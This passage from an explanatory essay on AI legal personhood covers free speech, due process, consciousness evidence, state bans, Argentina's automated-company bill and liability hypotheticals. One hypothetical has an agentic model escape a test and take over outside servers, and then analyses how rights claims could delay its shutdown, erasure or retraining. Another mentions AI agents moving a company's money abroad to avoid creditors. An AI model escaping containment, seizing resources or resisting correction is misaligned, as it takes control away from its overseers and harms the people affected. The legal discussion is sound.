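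The listeners' right is the strongest argument for protection, because a reader can learn from a sentence that nobody intended. Its weakness is that the classic cases concerned material written by people. The editorial control argument fits a developer's decision to make a model refuse requests for bullying tips, but it fits much less well when a chatbot tells a teenager something its developer never foresaw.

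Courts have not settled when the First Amendment protects algorithmic output. A Georgia state court suggested that chatbot output could be expressive, according to Davis+Gilbert's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment?*. In August 2026 a federal judge in California found that personalized social media feeds are not the platform's own speech. Mondaq's *The Pipe, Not The Posts* reports that he compared them to a mirror of the user's interests. A court could reach the same conclusion about a chatbot that adapts to each user.

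More rulings are likely. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, by the free speech group FIRE, cites a count of nearly 100 liability suits against AI developers. In one, the widow of a man killed in a shooting at Florida State University told a court in October that free speech does not shield OpenAI (Capriel 2026, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). FIRE fears that broad liability would make developers strip out useful information. It draws on a case in which an appeals court refused to hold the publisher of a mushroom guide liable after two people who trusted the guide needed liver transplants.

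The law is clearer on copyright, which is a separate question. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register a copyright for a picture that his AI system had made without a human author. In March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear his case, which left the requirement of human authorship in place. An appeals court had ruled in 2022 that his system could not be an inventor. Both results rest on statutes, so Congress could change them. They also don't decide whether the First Amendment protects AI output, since the government can't ban a book just because nobody owns the copyright.

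### Due process, servitude and equal protection

The Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments forbid the government from taking a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law, which usually means notice and a fair hearing. A developer already has this protection for its model, which is its property. For the model itself to have it, a court would have to accept that the model is a person.

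Even then, due process would protect an AI system only from governments. A regulator would have to give the model a hearing before deleting it, but its private developer could delete or retrain it at any time, and would probably do so far more often.

The Thirteenth Amendment forbids private owners as well as governments to keep slaves, and it bans slavery without mentioning persons. In 2011 an animal rights group sued SeaWorld under the amendment on behalf of five orcas, but a federal judge in California dismissed the case the next year, ruling that the amendment protects only people. Only the AI itself could hold this right, since a company can't be a slave. The amendment also leaves no room for compromise. If it covered one commercial model, the developer could no longer own that model or sell its labour, and the same rule would immediately apply to every similar system. Judges who thought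 AI systems deserved some protection would therefore have good reason to look for it elsewhere in the law.

Equal protection requires a state to justify treating people differently. Companies have this right too, but it gives them little protection, because courts accept almost any reasonable justification unless a law singles out people by a trait such as race. An AI system that won personhood could therefore still lose a challenge to a law that barred it from running a company. Only a ruling that put discrimination against AI systems in the same category as racial discrimination would change that.

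### What the evidence on consciousness can support

Only a claim based on the AI's own interests depends on its moral status. The argument is that any being able to suffer has interests that count, whatever it is made of, and that the law should not let an owner do whatever they like with it. Solum expected people's everyday experience with AI systems and well-confirmed theories of how brains produce consciousness to decide whether a system qualifies.

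People now have the experience, but it is weaker evidence than Solum hoped. He reasoned that if only conscious beings had ever behaved in a certain way, an AI's behaving that way would be evidence that it was conscious. But a language model learns from vast amounts of text in which people describe their feelings, so it could produce the same descriptions without having any feelings. Developers also train models in how to talk about themselves. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6, when asked, put the chance that it was conscious at 15% to 20%. That answer may show little more than what the model had learned to say.

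Experiments on a model's internal activity avoid part of this problem. In October 2025 Anthropic researchers identified patterns of activity that corresponded to particular concepts. They inserted those patterns while a model was doing something unrelated, and asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. Their best models named the concept about 20% of the time, and rarely reported an unusual thought when the researchers had inserted nothing. This suggests that some models have a limited ability to report on their internal states. The researchers left open whether the models feel anything.

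Theories of consciousness are no more settled. A 2025 study in *Nature* tested two leading theories using brain recordings from 256 people, and the results contradicted important predictions of both. The philosophers Patrick Butlin and Robert Long and their colleagues try to work around this disagreement by checking AI systems for features that several theories link to consciousness. In 2023 they found no AI system that was a strong candidate for consciousness, but no obvious technical barrier to building one. Their method assumes that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness, which some theorists deny.

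If AI systems can suffer and the law treats them purely as property, companies may cause suffering on a vast scale. If they can't suffer, a constitutional right would restrict people's control over machines for no benefit, and the right would be very hard to undo. Laws against cruel treatment would be a better response to this uncertainty, because legislators could strengthen or repeal them as the evidence changed.

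### Forrest and her critics

Katherine Forrest, a former federal judge, thinks courts will have to consider whether AI systems have constitutional rights even if the science is not ready. In a 2024 essay in the *Yale Law Journal Forum*, she argued that the legal meaning of "person" has changed throughout American history. She thinks that ruling out AI sentience would be scientifically questionable and ethically unwise, and that AI sentience may differ from human sentience. She raises the possibility of rights to free speech, free association and protection from unreasonable searches. She asks whether a judge would tell an AI that it was merely property if it had convinced the court that it could think and was unhappy with its treatment. She also warns that if AI systems become more powerful than people, they might apply the same logic to us.

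Ehrett, a lawyer who has worked for the Senate Judiciary Committee, replies that this last point is a reason to stop building such systems, not to give them rights. He thinks rights belong to human beings by nature, and that AI systems are tools that predict words without understanding them. That description is hard to reconcile with models that prove famous theorems, but his conclusion doesn't depend on it, because a system could be brilliant at mathematics and feel nothing. His best argument is that if AI systems earned personhood by scoring well on cognitive tests, people with intellectual disabilities might come to seem less than full persons. This counts against rights based on intelligence, but not against rights based on the capacity to suffer, which people with intellectual disabilities share.

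Move to Amend (2026), a campaign to end the constitutional rights of companies, rejects AI rights because it sees AI as an instrument of its corporate owners. It points out that companies can challenge regulation without a court declaring AI a person. They can claim that limits on a model's output violate their own free speech, or that a duty to reveal how they train it is an unconstitutional search. These claims are a more immediate threat to regulation than AI personhood, because companies are already legal persons. Quartz reports that Anthropic made a related argument when it sued the Pentagon, accusing it of compelling speech by trying to force the company to build tools it finds unconscionable.

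*Tool or Colleague?* traces the mistake to language. People say that a chatbot "learns" or "wants" something, and when its answers surprise them, they take their surprise as evidence of a mind. The essay quotes the philosopher Mary Midgley, who held that nobody can treat one thing as both a tool and a colleague. But the law does something similar with companies, which are legal persons even though shareholders own their stock. Still, the warning about language applies to Solum's jury, whose members would have spent years talking to products designed to seem friendly.

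### Which AI would hold the right?

Suppose a court did recognise a right. It would then have to say what held it, and there are at least three candidates.

- **The weights**, the file of numbers that training produces. One file can serve millions of people at once, and a developer changes it every time it retrains the model.
- **A running copy**, which handles one conversation or task. If this held the right, closing a chat window might count as ending a person's life.
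- **A persona**, such as the character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones* that Setzer talked to. One model can play thousands of characters, and a developer can move a character to a newer model.

Ehrett raises the same problem for liability, because a chatbot is only an interface to a model that runs across many data centres. The problem doesn't arise for humans, since each has one body and the law can count bodies.

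Voting makes it urgent to decide whether rights belong to each copy of a model or to its weights. About 270,000 people in Wyoming voted in the 2024 presidential election. If each copy could vote, a million copies of one model would outnumber them by almost four to one, and an operator could start those copies in an afternoon. If the weights held the right, the model would have one vote, but its developer could create a second voter by changing a few of the weights.

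Personhood alone would not let AI systems vote, because the Constitution's voting amendments protect citizens, and an AI system would have to be naturalised first. The census might become a problem sooner. The Fourteenth Amendment divides seats in the House of Representatives among the states by counting the "whole number of persons" in each. A seat represented about 761,000 people after the 2020 census, so a million copies in one data centre could count for more than a seat. Courts could avoid this by reading "person" differently in different parts of the amendment. They already do so for companies, which have a right to due process but aren't counted in the census.

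### When a regulator orders a model withdrawn

Suppose Congress has created a federal regulator for dangerous AI. Ten million people use a particular model for writing, and the model can also act as an agent. It escapes from a test and takes over outside servers. The regulator orders the developer to cut off all access within 24 hours and erase every copy of the weights.

The developer would probably begin with free speech. FIRE's *What can burning a draft card teach us about agentic AI?* suggests applying the test that the Supreme Court devised in 1968 for conduct that also carries a message. The government must be acting within its powers, for an important purpose unrelated to suppressing expression, and must restrict speech no more than necessary. Stopping attacks on servers is such a purpose. The developer's best argument would be that the regulator could disable the agent and leave the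 writing assistant running. If the regulator had acted because the model criticised the president, the order would almost certainly fail.

The developer could also demand a hearing about its property, but not necessarily before the shutdown. In 1908 the Supreme Court let Chicago destroy rotten poultry first and hear the owner's objections later. Compensation would be harder to win, because the Court has said that owners of commercial goods should expect new rules to make some of them worthless.

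Users could claim a right to receive the model's output, and under Conway's ruling the developer could make that claim for them. Either would have to persuade the court that the output is speech, and might still lose. In January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that would ban TikTok, which had 170 million American users, unless its Chinese owner sold it. Users could reasonably ask for time to retrieve their work. Columbia Journalism Review notes that journalists also risk having to reveal confidential material they have typed into a chatbot.

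If Congress made AI models legal persons for practical reasons, as New Zealand did with the Whanganui River, a guardian might have a right to object to a model's shutdown. The law could make an exception for emergencies so that an objection wouldn't delay the shutdown.

A claim on the model's own behalf would change more. The poultry rule works because money can make up for a mistake, but no later hearing would help a model that the developer had already erased. A court that regarded the model as a person would therefore probably allow an immediate shutdown but forbid erasure until after a trial. The weights would stay in storage, where somebody could steal or restart them. If each running copy were a person, the regulator might have to hold millions of hearings and could not meet its own deadline. Retraining the model to remove the fault might require the court's permission, since it would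 alter the person the court was protecting.

Speech and property claims can delay human oversight or narrow an order, but the rights at stake belong to people and companies. If a model had a right of its own, correcting or erasing it could wrong the model itself. Such a right could also put the United States in breach of a treaty on escaped models, because under the Vienna Convention a country cannot use its domestic law to justify breaking a treaty.

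## State bans on AI personhood and Argentina's plan for non-human corporations

American courts have not decided whether an AI system can hold constitutional rights, but several state legislatures have already barred AI systems from becoming any kind of legal person. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, wants to let AI systems run companies that need no human shareholders. If he succeeds, such a company will eventually sign a contract with a firm in a state that has tried to keep AI systems out of corporate roles.

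### Four state laws and a stalled bill

Idaho passed the first ban in 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT. Under its law, AI, animals, inanimate objects and environmental elements such as rivers "shall not be granted personhood". AI was almost an afterthought, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), because the public debate was mainly about environmentalism and animal rights. Voters in Toledo, Ohio, had approved a bill of rights for Lake Erie in 2019, which a federal judge struck down a year later.

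By September 2026, legislators in 12 states had introduced bills to ban AI personhood, and four of the bills had become law. Katherine Forrest, a former judge who expects courts to face claims for AI rights, discusses several of the bills in *The Personhood Predicament*, a podcast from her law firm, Paul, Weiss.

| State | Status | Effect on AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | In force since July 2022 | No personhood in the state |
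| North Dakota | Enacted in 2023 | Outside the legal definition of "person" |
| Utah | Enacted in 2024 | No government body may grant or recognise their personhood |
| Tennessee | Enacted in 2026 | Outside the definition of "person", as are algorithms, software, hardware and machines of any type |
| Ohio, House Bill 469 | Stalled in committee | No personhood, property, marriage or company office |

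The Ohio bill begins much like Idaho's law: "No AI system shall be granted the status of person." It then forbids anyone to consider an AI system to possess "consciousness, self-awareness, or similar traits of living beings" (quoted in Ehrett). It also makes the owner or user who directed an AI system responsible for any harm it causes. The bill will lapse at the end of December 2026 unless the legislature passes it first.

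Tammy Nichols, who introduced Idaho's bill, told the law professor Sital Kalantry that AI personhood could undermine natural rights, which Nichols believes come from the Creator. She said it could also give machines the same standing in court as people or companies. Thaddeus Claggett, the sponsor of Ohio's bill, also gives religious reasons. He told reporters that a donkey's ability to speak would not make it human.

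In *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, Kalantry objects that Idaho and Utah define a person by human genetics, an idea they took from laws protecting embryos. She argues that this definition can't explain why companies are persons, and both states had to write exceptions for companies into their bans. Her objection weakens the sponsors' reasoning more than the laws themselves, since a legislature can give legal personality to companies and not to AI on the grounds that it is useful only for companies.

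Idaho's exception covers legal entities that the state recognised "prior to July 1, 2022". This probably means the kinds of entity that existed then, because otherwise the exception would leave out every company founded since. If so, a new kind of entity, such as an AI-run company, might fall outside it.

The four laws leave open whether something that isn't a person can run a company. Forrest points out that someone could form a company that owns only an AI model and acts only through it. Delaware, where most of the largest American companies are incorporated, limits this by requiring every corporate director to be a human being. Limited liability companies have looser rules, and since 2021 Wyoming has recognised some whose members manage them through software. Ohio's bill would close much of the gap by barring AI systems from serving as officers, directors or managers.

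### What a state ban can settle

State law governs most property, contracts, marriages and company formation, so a state can effectively stop an AI system from owning a house or suing a landlord. AI systems couldn't do these things before the bans either, so the bans mainly affect judges, who might otherwise have extended these rights to AI systems case by case.

A state can't settle a question of federal constitutional law. If the Supreme Court held that an AI system was a "person" under the Fourteenth Amendment, that ruling would override Idaho's law. Congress could also grant AI systems federal rights, such as the right to hold a patent, regardless of state law. The bans also don't affect developers' own free speech claims.

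### Milei's non-human corporation

Milei set out his plan in the Financial Times on 4 June 2026. According to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*, his deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, contributed to the article. Milei offered AI companies freedom from AI regulation, low corporate taxes and a new kind of company operated by AI agents or robots. Futurism quotes him as saying that in such a company "human shareholders may participate, but are not required". He argued that limited liability had made major economic innovations possible, and that AI now needed something similar.

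The bill he had sent to Congress six days earlier would require more human involvement than the article suggests. It would replace the general companies law, in force since 1972, and create two relevant types of company.

The first is the automated company, which does business through algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees. Its name must include the word "Automated", according to the law firm Marval's summary, *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*. Computer scientists at the University of Buenos Aires concluded that the original text allowed AI agents to fill the board, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial*. The AI itself would not become a legal person. The company would hold the rights and own the assets, which it would use to pay for any damage its AI systems caused.

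The second form is for decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, whose members hold digital tokens and whose rules run as software on a shared ledger called a blockchain. The bill requires a DAO to have human administrators and to identify its token holders. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) notes that the human promoter who sets up a DAO would have unlimited liability for its obligations at formation, until the DAO is properly registered. The DAO would also need a human compliance officer where money-laundering rules apply.

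A DAO's token holders would therefore own it. An automated company without human shareholders would most likely belong to another company, since the bill lets one single-member company own a share in another. A creditor might have to search through several companies to find a person.

The bill has met more resistance in the Senate than Milei's article led investors to expect. Its supporters revived it in committee in August, as Ybarra reported in *Senado* (2026), and Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party's senators, promised to require automated companies to have responsible humans. A month later, the text still lacked the promised changes, according to C5N's *Distintas ONGs piden frenar las sociedades automatizadas*. More than 30 civil society organisations then asked Bullrich to delete both forms.

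Infobae's *Organizaciones civiles le pidieron a Patricia Bullrich eliminar las sociedades automatizadas* (2026) summarises the civil organisations' letter. They wanted a public hearing and a rule that a person must authorise any significant corporate act taken through AI. They also said the government had rejected all seventeen minimum conditions put forward at the first committee meeting in June. The country's main industrial employers' association also opposed both forms, even though the plan was meant to attract business.

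Congress can't pass the bill in December 2026 unless Milei changes the agenda. He called an extraordinary session for that month, in which the two chambers may consider only the matters he lists (El Litoral, *Con Presupuesto y reforma electoral en la mira*, 2026). The companies bill is not among the eleven items listed (Ámbito, *Presupuesto 2027, Súper RIGI, ley de Soberanía y más*, 2026). Ordinary sessions resume in March 2027. A rival bill in the lower house (Cámara de Diputados, *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*) would also create automated companies, but with rules on human responsibility and on identifying a company's real owners.

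### Europe's electronic persons

In a 2017 resolution on robotics, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a future legal status for the most sophisticated robots as "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". Ehrett notes that Parliament wanted to assign liability and was not proposing a general set of rights. The same resolution suggested compulsory insurance and a compensation fund.

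More than 150 experts in AI, law and ethics objected in an open letter the next year. They thought Parliament had overestimated what robots could do, and they argued that no existing legal model fitted. In their view, treating a robot like a human being would give it human rights, a company needs people to direct it, and a trust needs a human trustee. Solum had already challenged the claim about trusts with his AI trustee, and Milei's plan challenges the claim about companies.

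The Commission never proposed the new status, and in 2020 Parliament concluded that AI systems didn't need legal personality. The EU instead extended manufacturers' liability to software. Member states must apply the new rules to products sold from 9 December 2026, and an injured person won't have to prove that the manufacturer was at fault. The rules cover injury, damaged property and lost data, but not breach of contract.

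### A default in Ohio

Suppose Argentina passes Milei's bill in its original form. Pampa Automated, a company run by AI agents, agrees to write stock-control software for a machine-parts maker in Dayton, Ohio, which pays $500,000 in advance. Pampa delivers nothing and has $120,000 left by the time the customer complains.

An Ohio court would probably accept that Pampa exists, because American courts ordinarily recognise a company if the place where it was formed does. Ohio requires foreign companies doing business in the state to get a licence, but a contract made without one is still valid. The absence of human negotiators wouldn't invalidate a contract either, because Ohio has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms.

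House Bill 469 might complicate this if it became law, because Pampa's managers would be AI systems. A court could decide that the ban applied only to Ohio companies, or it could refuse to recognise Pampa on grounds of public policy. Refusal would hurt the Ohio firm, which needs Pampa to be a legal person in order to sue it. If the firm could find the people behind Pampa, it could then ask the court to hold them personally liable, as courts sometimes do when people trade through a company that was never validly formed.

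The firm would next have to show that the Ohio court has jurisdiction over Pampa. One contract with an Ohio customer isn't always enough, so a careful buyer would have named the court in the contract. If the firm won, Pampa would owe it the money but couldn't pay.

To recover the rest, the firm would have to collect from somebody else. American courts generally decide who is liable for a company's debts under the law of the place where it was formed, in this case Argentina. If Pampa were a DAO, its administrators would be liable for deliberate wrongdoing, abuse of their powers or breaking the law, but not simply because the company had failed. The promoter's liability would have ended at registration. Ohio law would not help much more. Its courts hold a shareholder liable only if the shareholder controlled the company completely and used that control for fraud or something similarly unlawful,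 which is hard to show when AI agents made the decisions.

The liability clause in House Bill 469 wouldn't solve the problem, because it makes the AI's owner or user responsible, and here Pampa is both.

The firm could use an Ohio judgment to seize a bank account Pampa held in the United States. To reach assets in Argentina, it would need an Argentine court to recognise the judgment. That court would check that the judgment was final, that the Ohio court had jurisdiction, that Pampa had received proper notice and that enforcement wouldn't violate Argentine public policy. An arbitration award would be easier to enforce, because both countries belong to the 1958 New York Convention on arbitration.

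Whichever route it chose, the firm could recover at most $120,000, or 24% of its money. If it spent $50,000 on lawyers, it would be left with at most $70,000, or 14%. Pampa's agents might also have moved its remaining money abroad before any court could freeze it.

People can do all of this with an ordinary shell company, but a director who empties one risks prosecution, whereas at Pampa perhaps no person decided anything. The word "Automated" in Pampa's name was a warning, and the Ohio firm could have protected itself by insisting on a bank guarantee or on paying after delivery. Someone injured by an automated company's delivery robot has no chance to negotiate, so compulsory insurance matters much more for accidents than for contracts. The Argentine organisations want insurance and mandatory audits in any future law on AI-run companies.

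### Who would benefit from the shield

Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute thinks AI personhood would mainly protect large companies. In *Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel, 2026), he argues that a firm could set up an AI entity, have it take risks the firm wouldn't take itself, and let it fail when something went wrong. Kalantry adds that American courts rarely let victims hold a company's owners liable.

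An automated company could serve the same purpose without the AI becoming a person. A developer could license its model to such a company for a fee that takes nearly all the company's income, leaving it too poor to compensate anyone it harms. A court might treat the fee as a sham or hold the developer liable for a defective product, but the victim would have to win that argument first.

Milei's comparison with earlier companies is also weakest here. Limited liability encouraged people to invest in risky businesses because they could lose only what they put in. A company without investors has nobody to encourage, so its limited liability would mostly benefit those who sell it services or take its profits.

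Milei replies that a defined legal category would make AI-run businesses easier to regulate, because regulators could identify them. He has a point, since an AI agent trading through an anonymous cryptocurrency account has no registered address. But according to Marval, his bill would also bar public registries and enforcement authorities from restricting its provisions or adding conditions to them, which would leave regulators with less power over these companies.

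The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears that companies with no human behind them could lobby politicians, sue people and become the most successful companies in the world. Milei compared his plan to the Dutch East India Company, and Harari answered that the company burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and then ruled the region as a private empire. The East India Company had human directors, so its history is better evidence of the danger of a state giving a company too much power than of a danger specific to AI.

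It is uncertain whether punishment would restrain such a company. AI Frontiers argues that an agent with goals needs money and computing power to pursue them, so fines or a ban on buying compute might work. Salib and Goldstein rely on a similar incentive. Brakel says nobody knows whether a fine affects an AI system as it affects a person. In experiments by Okamoto and colleagues, stating a penalty could backfire, which gives some reason for doubt. The owners could also replace an agent that had been caught.

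### Whether the bans are premature

Supporters of the bans want people to remain answerable for what AI systems do, but denying an AI legal personality doesn't establish who should pay. Kalantry describes a more direct approach in California, where a state law stops defendants in civil cases from arguing that the AI acted autonomously. This would do more for most victims than Idaho's ban, though like any liability rule it depends on finding a defendant who can pay.

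AI Frontiers' strongest objection is to clauses on consciousness like Ohio's, because legislators can't settle an open scientific question by vote. Forrest's co-host, Scott Caravello, points out that the clause would apply no matter what traits AI systems developed. It also doesn't help people harmed by AI systems, because a company can be held liable for a system's actions whether or not the system is conscious.

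Its broader warning that bans could lock in decisions people later regret is less convincing, because a legislature can repeal a ban by majority vote. Abolishing companies that already own property and owe money would be much messier, since their creditors, customers and business partners would have claims. For a lawmaker who is unsure, a mistaken ban is therefore easier to correct than a mistaken grant of personhood.

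Forrest would neither ban AI personhood nor grant it yet. AI Frontiers would ban specific practices, such as AI voting or marriage between people and AI systems, and test limited forms of legal status on a small scale. Sturzenegger has also called Argentina's plan an "experiment", but it is a general companies law open to everyone, whereas a cautious trial would limit how many companies could take part and how much they could own.

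### What American voters think

In a June 2026 poll of registered American voters by the news service The Center Square and the pollster Noble Predictive Insights, 77% said AI should always be treated as a tool controlled by humans, while 11% said advanced AI systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood. Brakel reports these figures without giving the sample size.

The gap is far too wide for sampling error to explain, so most voters clearly prefer human control when the choice is put that way. But the second answer covers rights as different as suing and voting, so voters who wanted AI systems to have only the right to sue had no obvious answer to choose. We can also learn little from the poll about Argentina's plan, because a company that AI agents run under a human administrator could count as a tool controlled by humans or as a first step away from human control.
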